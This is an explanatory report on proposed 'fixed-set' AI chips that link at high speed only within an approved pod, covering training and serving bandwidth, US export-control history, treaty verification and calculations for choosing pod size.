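# Fixed-set AI chips: accelerators that connect at high speed only to an approved group of peers

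## What a fixed-set design is and how AI chips work together

A fixed-set design is a proposed restriction on AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Each accelerator could exchange data at high speed with a small group of others chosen in advance, but only very slowly with everything else. This group is called a pod, and recording which chips belong to it is called pairing. The aim is to keep each pod useful for running AI models while making it hard to join many pods into a cluster that could train a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capabilities.

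*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a pod with 128 chips. Data moves between chips in the pod at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or more, but between the pod and the outside world at only around 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), enough for about forty pages of plain text every second. A data center could hold a thousand of these pods, and each could answer users' questions, but chips in different pods could not work closely together.

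Scher and Thiergart would place this limit in the network equipment around ordinary chips, where inspectors and cameras can check it. A fixed set in the strict sense places it in the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a pod in which each chip is authorized to connect only to the other members. A root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks that its firmware is genuine, would protect the arrangement. A chip would stop working if it detected altered firmware or an extra chip attached to the pod.

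No published work describes a chip that has this restriction. O'Gara and colleagues still list the basic parameters as open questions, including pod size, outside bandwidth and how to replace broken chips securely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the fixed set as an idea worth pursuing, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists networking limits among the on-chip features that still need time for research and development. Little had changed by April 2026, when Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Ansari found that international proposals depend on several mechanisms, including hardware-enabled enforcement, that "do not yet exist at governance grade". The version that relies on network equipment is probably closer to ready, since Scher and Thiergart expect it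 to need only minor modifications to existing technology.

### Chips, racks and clusters

Accelerators in data centers seldom work alone. A server is a computer with one or more ordinary processors (CPUs) and several accelerators, often eight. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a cluster is a set of racks on a shared network. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for drawing images.

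The recent Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA lists as in full production, shows the speeds involved. Within the rack, NVLink, a system of links and switches, gives each GPU 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, or 216 TB/s for the whole rack. A separate network beyond the rack gives each GPU 0.45 TB/s, or 32.4 TB/s for the rack. These figures combine both directions, so one GPU can send 1.5 TB/s to its neighbors in the rack and about 0.23 TB/s to the rest of the cluster. (Older descriptions give 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported that NVIDIA lowered the figure in the autumn of 2026.) NVIDIA's 40-rack POD, which Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes, is unrelated to the pods of a fixed set.

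Meta's MTIA 300, an accelerator built mainly to train models that rank and recommend content, has a similar layout on a smaller scale. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack of 16 accelerators, each with 800 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of bandwidth within the rack and 200 GB/s between racks.

Ordinary clusters already have faster links inside a group than outside it, by a factor of about seven for the NVIDIA rack and four for Meta's. Software can hide much of a drop that size. Bland and colleagues measured 838 GB/s for one common type of exchange among 128 accelerators in eight racks. Only 200 GB/s was available between racks, but most of the data moved over the faster links inside each rack. A pod boundary that only halved or quartered the normal outside speed would probably do little to stop training. The 1 Mb/s in the 128-chip example is a far larger cut, since an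 NVL72 rack can send data to the rest of its cluster about 130 million times faster.

A fixed set also differs from Meta's system in what determines where the boundary lies. In Meta's system, the operator can wire each network port either to the switches inside the rack or to those between racks, and can later change how many go to each. In a fixed set, the chip's list of approved peers would set the boundary, and the operator could not change it by rewiring the building.

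### Why training uses more chips than serving

Training a frontier model takes more arithmetic than a small group of chips can finish in a useful time. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs as typical for a frontier developer. The H100 is two generations older than Rubin. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA projects how many GPUs it would take to train a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in one month. The chart's scale runs from 4,000 to 128,000 GPUs.

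Serving a model, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The minimum number of chips depends mostly on memory, because together they must hold the model. Scher and Thiergart put this minimum at around ten chips for some of the best models of 2024. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, are slightly too large for a server with eight H100s. They add that larger groups, perhaps of around 128 chips, serve a model considerably more efficiently than the minimum.

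Newer chips have more memory, which keeps the number needed to serve a model low even as models grow. NVIDIA's example model with 10 trillion parameters would occupy 20 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a common degree of compression for serving, the model would fill about half of that memory and leave the rest for users' requests. So one rack could serve a model that would take thousands of GPUs a full month to train.

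### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Its parameters are arranged in layers, often about a hundred. In one training step, a batch of text passes through the layers in order. Each layer computes a new list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and the last layer predicts the next token. The software compares the predictions with the real text, then works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. These corrections make up the gradient, which has one entry per parameter and is therefore about as large as the model. The software then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. A long training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

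With thousands of chips, developers have to divide the step, and they have three main ways of doing so.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. Group *i* ends up with its own gradient, *g*ᵢ, which reflects only the text it has processed. For the copies to remain identical, every group must apply the same correction, so the groups average their gradients before anyone updates anything. With *N* groups and the simplest update rule, the new parameters are

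θ_new = θ_old − η · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_N) / *N*

where θ stands for the parameters and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The operation that adds up the gradients and returns the total to everyone is an all-reduce. In a common version the groups form a ring and cut their gradients into pieces. Each group passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along, until every piece has a complete total somewhere in the ring; a second trip around the ring then delivers the totals to all. Each group sends nearly twice the size of the gradient in the process. Scher and Thiergart use a leaner arrangement as their baseline, in which a central machine does the adding and each group sends one gradient and receives one back. Either way, what crosses the links is a quantity of data about the size of the model, at every step. Giving each group less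 text to process does not make it any smaller.

Tensor parallelism divides the work inside a single layer. Much of a layer consists of multiplying the activations by large tables of parameters, and two chips can each hold half of every table. Suppose a layer takes activations *X*, multiplies them by a table *A*, applies a simple function *f* to each number and multiplies the result by a second table *B*. If the first chip holds the left half of *A* and the top half of *B*, and the second chip holds the other halves, then

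*f*(*XA*)*B* = *f*(*XA*₁)*B*₁ + *f*(*XA*₂)*B*₂

Each chip can compute one of the two terms by itself, but the chips must add the terms together to get the layer's output, which means exchanging activations for every token in the batch. This exchange typically happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or hundreds of times per step in a large model. The chips can do little else until each exchange finishes, so tensor parallelism depends on the fastest links available, and developers usually keep it within a server or a rack.

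Pipeline parallelism divides the model between layers. One group of chips might hold layers 1 to 25, the next group layers 26 to 50, and so on. The first group runs the text through its layers and passes the resulting activations to the second, and corrections of the same size later travel back. Developers split the batch into smaller portions so that later groups can start before the first has finished the whole batch. Data for each token crosses each boundary between groups only once in each direction, which creates far less traffic than tensor parallelism. The amount of traffic depends on how much text is in the batch and how many numbers represent each token, and hardly at all on the total number of parameters.

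Large training runs combine these forms of parallelism. Scher and Thiergart calculated their figure of 128 chips by dividing the number of GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B by the number of copies of the model, so a pod of that size holds exactly one copy. The pod can run tensor and pipeline parallelism internally at full speed, while gradients would have to cross the slow channel to other pods. If a developer instead spread one copy over several pods, activations would have to cross that channel. Scher and Thiergart base their example limits on gradients alone and say that a thorough limit would also have to cover other forms of parallelism.

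### One request to a served model

Suppose a user sends a question to a model that runs on one pod. The pod, or a server outside it, converts the question into a few hundred tokens. The chips process these together in one pass through all the layers, a phase known as prefill, and keep some of the intermediate results in memory. The model then produces the first token of its answer. The chips run that token through the layers to produce the second token, and repeat the process until the answer is complete. This second phase, decoding, is slower because the chips produce the tokens one at a time.

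The chips inside the pod exchange a lot of data. If they split each layer by tensor parallelism, they exchange activations at every layer, as they do in training. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized blocks, and its activations have to travel to whichever chips hold those blocks. All of this traffic stays inside the pod, while the question enters and the answer leaves as tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 17 bits, whereas its activations inside the model take tens or hundreds of thousands of bits.

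Serving a model requires less bandwidth between pods than training it because the model does not change while it answers. Two pods serving the same model to different users could lose their connection to each other without any effect on their answers. If they were training the model together, they would have to combine their updates into one new version after every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means sending about 810 gigabytes each way per step, which would take about 75 days over a 1 Mb/s channel. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training this model needs more than a million times as much outside bandwidth per pod as serving it, before any compression.

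The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the example. The model has to be loaded into the pod before it can answer anything, and that transfer is as large as a gradient. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that would periodically allow a pod full-speed communication, for instance once every 48 hours. They also note that images and other non-text data have different requirements. Some serving systems also now extend beyond a single rack of GPUs. NVIDIA advertises up to 35 times more output per megawatt on trillion-parameter models when a Vera Rubin rack works with racks of another of its chips, the Groq 3 LPX. A pod limited to the GPU rack would probably lose that gain, so a designer would have to pair both kinds of chip.

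### What the restriction limits

A chip in a fixed set would compute as fast as any other chip of its model and communicate just as fast within its pod. The restriction reduces the effective cluster size, which is the number of chips that can usefully work on one training run, however they are wired together. An operator with 1,000 pods of 128 chips could use all 128,000 chips for serving, but could usefully put only about 128 on a single training run by the usual methods.

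A frontier training run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take about 195 years on one pod of 128 equally fast chips. The limit on pod size would hinder smaller projects much less, since a pod could still train a modest model from scratch or adapt an existing one.

Effective cluster size also depends on how people train models, which the chip's designer does not control. In low-communication training, separate groups of chips work for many steps between exchanges or compress what they send, so they can cooperate over slower links. O'Gara and colleagues expect that improvements in these methods could become a bigger problem for the design than physical tampering or detours around the restricted links.

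## Deciding what the restriction must prevent and permit

The right pod size and outside bandwidth depend on which training run the restriction has to stop, who might attempt it, and what buyers must still be able to do with their chips. Proposals for fixed sets differ on all three. The idea originated in US export controls on China, after a simpler limit on chip-to-chip communication failed.

### The 2022 limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

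In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. It classified the chips as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090. A chip belonged in 3A090 only if it reached thresholds for both computing performance and communication. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the communication measure as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the total speed at which a chip can send and receive data. BIS set that threshold at 600 GB/s, the NVLink speed of NVIDIA's A100.

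A manufacturer could therefore avoid the license requirement by slowing a chip's links without reducing its computing performance. NVIDIA did this with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and the H800 was an H100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 GB/s to 400. BIS judged that such chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). In October 2023 BIS dropped the communication threshold and defined the category by computing performance, in total and per unit of chip area, so the A800 and H800 then needed licenses too.

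By that time Chinese companies had bought many of them. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. According to its technical report, the main training run used 2,048 H800s and took less than two months. The engineers put considerable work into communication. They sent each token to experts on at most four servers, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data, and scheduled most communication to happen while the chips were computing.

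The episode suggests that a capable developer can work around a halving of chip link speed with little more than some extra engineering. It also shows that manufacturers will design products just under a published threshold. A limit should therefore be based on a calculation of what the forbidden training run needs, not on the specifications of an existing chip.

The H800 is much weaker evidence about fixed sets, because the 2022 rule slowed the links between neighboring chips and let buyers connect as many chips as they liked, which is nearly the opposite of what a fixed set would do. DeepSeek's servers communicated over ordinary network ports at about 50 GB/s per chip, the same as in a typical H100 cluster. Any 256 of its chips could send a combined 12,800 GB/s to the rest of the cluster. The fixed set that BIS described in 2023 would have limited a group of that size to 1 GB/s.

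### The 2023 request for comment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) raised the idea in the same October rule that removed the communication threshold. It asked the public about "technical solutions" that would keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers, to prevent the training of large "dual-use" foundation models, which are general-purpose models with both civilian and military applications. BIS suggested that it could exempt products with an effective safeguard from 3A090 and 4A090.

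Its example was a product containing accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards, with high-speed links among up to, say, 256 accelerators. Communication with anything outside the product would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. In one version, each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, and a tamperproof root of trust would hold the keys. BIS expected such a product to remain useful for training at small or medium scale.

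The outside limit in this example is 8,000 times higher than the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart later suggested. Whether it is low enough depends on the training methods available. Limiting traffic in only one direction would still constrain data parallelism, which needs traffic both ways. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, an operator could load a new model into the pod at full speed, without needing a switch that periodically opens the connection.

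BIS asked respondents for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, estimates of time and cost, and evidence that customers would buy the product. The exemption could be valuable to manufacturers. *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the reply to the rule from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, puts China at 35% of US chip sales in 2022, although that figure covers all types of chips. Demand is harder to predict, since the association also reported that foreign customers were turning to non-US components to avoid the risk of future controls. A chip with a built-in US restriction might give them another reason to switch.

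In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, published a paper whose subtitle repeats BIS's wording about exempting items classified under 3A090 and 4A090. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, credit the paper with introducing the concept of a "fixed set", though BIS's example already contained the main parts of the idea. Ansari notes that the H100 already had the fast internal links a fixed set would need, but no mechanism to enforce the limit on connections outside the set.

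The RAND paper also proposed offline licensing, under which a chip would fall to 1% of its computing performance when its license expired. This would give an authority control over everything the chip does, including serving models. A fixed set is a milder restriction, and probably a more acceptable one, because each pod keeps working indefinitely without renewals. But an authority that discovers a misused pod cannot switch it off.

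Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers took up BIS's idea the same month in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ansari traces the figure of less than 1 GB/s outside a preauthorized pod through this report to the BIS request. Aarne, Fist and Withers saw export enforcement as the near-term use of restrictions built into chips, and international agreements as a later one. They recommended paying for the research by having the government promise chip companies future access to export markets if the companies built in specified security features. They estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the underlying hardware secure enough.

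### What a pod would still allow

The US controls aim to do more than stop large foundation models. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance among its concerns, and much of the relevant AI does not need a large cluster. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), another response to the 2023 rule, estimates that training a cutting-edge foundation model cost-effectively takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. Leading specialized models, such as those for writing code, predicting protein sequences, classifying images and steering robots, took only tens to hundreds at the time.

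A pod of 256 accelerators could train most of these specialized models without any outside communication. It could also run a large model that somebody else had trained, and BIS names the deployment of military AI as a concern alongside its development. An exemption for fixed sets would therefore make sense only if the exporting government accepts these uses, or has some other way to prevent them.For models too large to train on a single pod, a natural measure of success is the slowdown

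*S* = (time to finish the forbidden run on paired chips) / (time on the same number of unrestricted chips)

where the operator uses the best training methods available in both cases. A designer might require *S* to be at least 100, so that a run of three months would take 25 years. That particular number is a policy choice. A tenfold slowdown would turn three months into two and a half years, which might be enough to keep a competitor behind but would not stop a patient government.

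If pods could not cooperate at all, and training time were inversely proportional to the number of chips, the slowdown would be

*S* = *N* / *n*

where *N* is the number of chips in the forbidden run and *n* is the number in a pod. For a run on 100,000 chips and pods of 256, *S* is about 390. For a run on 10,000 chips it is only 39, so pods of that size would fail a 100-fold test even if their outside bandwidth were zero. DeepSeek-V3 would have fared better still. Its training used 2,048 chips, so *S* is 8, and a single pod of 256 H800s could have completed the main run in about 14 months at the same efficiency. BIS's example would have delayed that model by a year without preventing it.

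These figures are upper limits, since any useful traffic between pods reduces the slowdown. The test also has to specify what the training run must achieve. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the arithmetic, an operator with one pod gets the model ten times sooner with the same chips. A test based on a level of capability will therefore need revision as methods improve. An amount of arithmetic is easier to check, but it will gradually stop corresponding to the danger.

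A specification also needs a measure for the uses it is meant to protect, because a design tested only on how much it slows prohibited uses could pass by making the paired group nearly useless. One option is to compare how many requests per hour a paired group and an unrestricted group of the same chips can serve, and to require that the paired group serve no more than, say, 5% fewer.

Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth thresholds would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

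### Exports to countries other than China

A later proposal would use fixed sets to counter smuggling. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that export limits should be looser for chips with built-in security features. He starts with a license exception under which a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent, each year. He would lower that limit to 200 in countries where he considers diversion likely, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, unless the chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS. Burga suggests that a manufacturer might earn the certificate by, for example, selling chips in fixed sets.

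The restriction must guard against a smuggler who sets up shell companies, which Burga says can cost as little as a few thousand dollars each. Under the cap of 1,700, six such companies could import 10,200 ordinary chips in a year and pass them to a single buyer, who could join them into one cluster. With a cap of 200 ordinary chips, the smuggler would need 51 companies. The six companies could still collect 10,200 chips in locked pods, but the buyer would have about 40 separate groups of 256. Honest customers could still serve models and do modest training.

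A suitable test would be the largest training run that a buyer could complete in a year with all the pods a smuggler might plausibly collect. For scale, the CNAS comments estimated that by 2025 smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if they tried.

Under Burga's draft rule, a feature must significantly reduce a chip's usefulness for training dual-use models. BIS would judge each application without a set pod size or data rate, because precise specifications are hard to write for technology that does not exist yet. Manufacturers would have to prove that their designs work. Circumvention must also be costly, for example by becoming more expensive as the number of chips grows. Fixed sets may have trouble meeting this requirement, since O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between otherwise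 intact pods.

Burga's proposal risks less than the 2023 request if the safeguard fails. BIS considered lifting controls on exports to China in return for a safeguard, so a broken safeguard would have given a rival government more usable chips. Burga would tighten the rules for ordinary chips and keep the existing limit for secure ones, so a broken safeguard would roughly restore the earlier situation. He rules out using the scheme for China or Russia because a motivated state might defeat any such mechanism. The exception he wanted to amend was part of a January 2025 rule on AI exports that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind, so his numbers are now mainly illustrative.

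### Verifying an international agreement

In an agreement between states, the likely violator is a government that owns the data centers and can have skilled engineers work on the chips for months. It is more capable than a smuggler, but a treaty can provide for inspectors. *Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It suggests that tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting signs of interference, could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari also argues for tamper evidence as the standard for treaty verification, comparing it to how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material.

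If chips are inspected regularly, the pairing does not have to last for the life of the chip, as long as inspectors would notice a break before a forbidden run could finish. If a run takes three months and inspectors visit every month, a government that opened all its pods the day after a visit would have completed only about a third of the run by the next one. Exported chips may never be inspected, so their hardware would have to resist attack for as long as the chips remained useful.

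The permitted use can also be narrower. Scher and Thiergart set their 1 Mb/s limit with text serving in mind, while BIS wanted to allow medium-scale training. States that agreed to halt frontier development might also want to restrict some training within a pod, which a fixed set cannot do.

Treaty negotiators have alternatives to fixed-set chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances, in some cases with existing hardware. Ansari likewise rates limits on cluster size that rely on outside infrastructure as near-term, meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari rates networking restrictions built into chips as speculative, the lowest of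 four levels, which covers concepts with no clear path to implementation.

A treaty could therefore rely on limits in the network equipment. But the restriction was originally meant for selling chips to a rival who won't allow inspectors, and that requires the version nobody yet knows how to build securely.

### Export policy in 2026

US policy has since moved toward selling some advanced chips to China without such a restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, allows case-by-case review of exports of NVIDIA's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, which BIS had presumed it would refuse. To qualify, a chip must fall below one limit on processing performance and another on memory bandwidth. The exporter must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent US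 laboratory must confirm the figure, but the rule sets no maximum for it. Locking H200s into pods would therefore not qualify a manufacturer for easier treatment.

Other conditions would make a special fixed-set product for China hard to export under this rule. The rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. A pod designed solely for export would have no American sales, so none could be shipped to China or Macau under this rule. A manufacturer might argue that a locked H200 is the same product as an ordinary one, and applicants are asked to explain any changes to a chip's specifications. It is unclear how BIS would treat that argument.

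The rule's safeguards depend largely on paperwork and the customer's conduct. For instance, recipients must screen their users and prevent unauthorized remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds the new requirements difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. A working fixed set could partly fill that gap. The institute also notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, so a restricted product would need the consent of both governments.

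BIS also considered limiting the quantity of chips. According to an analysis from Fudan University, news outlets reported in March 2026 on a draft that would have based licensing on how much computing power a company intended to acquire, but the government withdrew the draft before formally issuing it. A quantity limit would restrict a company that wanted 50,000 chips to serve a popular model, whereas a fixed set would let the company have all the chips and only prevent it from using them together.

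The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips classified under 3A090 or 4A090 to have security mechanisms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives periodic location checks as an example. The bill would leave restrictions on a chip's performance to later study. Location checks can help reveal that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but they don't limit how many chips work together once they arrive.

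## Choosing how many chips belong to a pod

A pod should have enough chips to serve current models efficiently but too few to train a model of concern by itself. Its memory limits how large a model it can train, and its speed limits how much training it can do in a given time. A designer can estimate both limits from a chip's published specifications. These limits apply to a pod working alone, and whether several pods could train one model together is a separate question.

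### How large a model a pod can train

During training, the chips must store much more than the model's parameters. Ordinary mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter so that small adjustments are not lost to rounding. Adam, the usual update rule, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. Each parameter therefore needs 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for the two averages. To serve the finished model, the chips need only the parameters, at 0.5 to 2 bytes each depending on how much the operator compresses them.

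The largest model that fits is

*P* = *n* · *M* / *b*

where *n* is the number of chips, *M* is the memory of each chip and *b* is the number of bytes per parameter. Eight chips with 80 GB each, the memory of an H100, can hold the training data for a model of 40 billion parameters. The same eight chips could serve a model of 320 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or nearly 1.3 trillion at half a byte. For 128 chips, the training ceiling is 640 billion parameters and the serving ceiling is between 5 and 20 trillion. All these figures are somewhat too high, because activations and users' requests also take up memory.

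A developer can raise the memory ceiling by storing the two running averages as 16-bit numbers. This cuts the memory needed per parameter from 16 bytes to 12, which raises the ceiling for 128 chips from 640 billion parameters to about 850 billion. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is slightly too large for the lower ceiling but fits under the higher one.

A developer can also move some of the data to CPU memory. This makes the system slower, and for serving, at least, it can be much slower. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a system that splits the work between GPUs and CPUs. It ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens per second for one request, and 33.6 in total for two. That is fast enough for one reader, but a server in a large GPU deployment can produce thousands of tokens per second.

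### How much training a pod can do

The second ceiling is the number of arithmetic operations that a pod can perform during a training run:

*C* = *n* · *F* · *u* · *t*

Here *F* is the peak speed of one chip, *u* is utilization, the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and *t* is time. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, which proposes secure processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, gives the H100's peak as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers it is half that. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example of utilization in training. For 128 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds,

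*C* = 128 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The pod's total is about 25 times lower, and the pod would need more than six years to reach the threshold.

Measured training speeds support the estimate. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 128 chips would perform 3.7 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. The developer gets about the same speed from 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization as from 8-bit arithmetic at 19%.

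For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, a pod's computing speed is a tighter limit than its memory. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a pod that performs 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens. A 640-billion-parameter model would fit in the same pod's memory, but the pod could train it on only about 100 billion tokens in that time, far too few to make good use of its size.

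Memory matters more relative to compute for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a pod of 128 H100s could process nearly 2 trillion tokens in 90 days, provided the model fits in the pod's memory.

### The same sums for a 2026 rack

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has fewer GPUs than the example pod but is much more capable. NVIDIA lists its training speed as 288 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 1,260 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 2,520 × 10¹⁵ with its 4-bit format. The table applies the two formulas to the rack and to a pod of 128 Rubin GPUs, again at 40% utilization for 90 days.

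| | 128 H100s | One rack (72 Rubin GPUs) | 128 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 10.2 TB | 20.7 TB | 36.9 TB |
| Largest trainable model, at 16 bytes per parameter | 640 billion | 1.3 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| Operations with 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations with 8-bit numbers | 8 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations with 4-bit numbers | not supported | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

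With 8-bit numbers, a single rack would get at least a third of the way to the EU threshold in 90 days and reach it in under eight months. If a developer can train well with 4-bit numbers, 128 Rubin GPUs would pass the threshold in 65 days. The rack's CPUs can also have up to 54 TB of their own memory. If the software used all of it, the memory limit on model size would rise from 1.3 trillion to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

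An estimate of 40% utilization may be too high for the lower precisions. In the Megatron Core measurements, 256 GB200s each reached 1,048 trillion operations per second when training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers. That is about a fifth of the peak for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. At the same utilization, a Vera Rubin rack would perform around 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fifth of the EU threshold.

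A designer should probably still use the higher figure. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, the main bottleneck in 8-bit training on Blackwell is work on the CPUs that direct the GPUs. Engineers can reduce that overhead in software long after the manufacturer has set the pod's size.

### Where the figure of 128 comes from

Scher and Thiergart wanted a pod large enough for efficient serving but not much larger. They based their number on the training layout of Llama 3.1 405B, with one copy of the model per pod, rather than on a serving system. By the memory formula, one copy needs 6.5 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves more than a third of the pod's memory for activations.

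A pod of 128 H100s can hold everything it needs to train Llama 3.1 405B, but it would have taken over a hundred times as long as Meta did, because Meta had well over a hundred such groups working at once.

The case for 128 chips as a pod size for serving models is weaker. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated to 128 from serving-speed data on 16 GPUs, which they call a major source of error, and they note that little public data existed on large serving clusters. They also suggest shrinking the pod when an operator uses techniques such as compression that let fewer chips serve more requests. An authority could restrict the serving of large models by using much smaller pods, for example of four chips.

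### How many chips large models are served on

Much more data on serving has appeared since 2024, most of it about open mixture-of-experts models. These models benefit from larger groups of chips because each chip can hold fewer experts. When four GPUs hold all the experts, the parameters fill much of their memory and leave little room for users' requests. Spreading the experts over 32 GPUs frees memory on each one, so it can work on more requests at once. But each token's activations then have to travel among more chips, so at some point adding chips stops helping.

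In 2025, some systems went beyond 128 chips. DeepSeek published two layouts for its V3 model, both with separate chips for prefill (processing the question) and decoding (generating the answer). *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes the larger one, in which decoding alone used 320 GPUs. Most of these held one expert each, and the rest held extra copies of the busiest experts. The other layout, according to an overview that the provider Atlas Cloud republished, had units of 32 GPUs for prefill and units of 144 for decoding.

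The chips that do prefill and the chips that do decoding would have to be in the same pod, because decoding needs the many intermediate results that prefill produces, and a slow outside link would delay their transfer. DeepSeek's second layout would therefore have needed a pod of at least 176 chips.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that roughly matched the performance of DeepSeek's own with fewer chips, using 96 H100s in 12 servers of eight. Each server took in 52,300 tokens per second and produced 22,300. A pod limit of 128 chips would have forced DeepSeek to rearrange its system but probably would not have made it much less efficient. The default setup in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide for users of the vLLM serving software, needs only eight H200s.

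Newer hardware has lowered the efficient number of chips. *ISER-MoE* (2026) documents a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, ran on part of a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The largest of the four configurations used 56 GPUs, with five groups of eight for prefill and one group of 16 for decoding, and handled 2,626 requests at a time. The other three handled fewer requests at a time and used 40 or 48 GPUs, so all four would fit in a pod of 64.

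However, the workload was favorable because it replayed the requests of coding agents, which send the same text repeatedly, and the system could reuse about 95% of its earlier prefill results. Users who send mostly new text would need more prefill chips. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested the same model on this type of rack. They also decoded across 16 GPUs, with four to twelve prefill workers for each decoding group. They credit the rack's advantage over ordinary eight-GPU servers to its 72 fast-linked GPUs, which keep the traffic between experts off the slower network.

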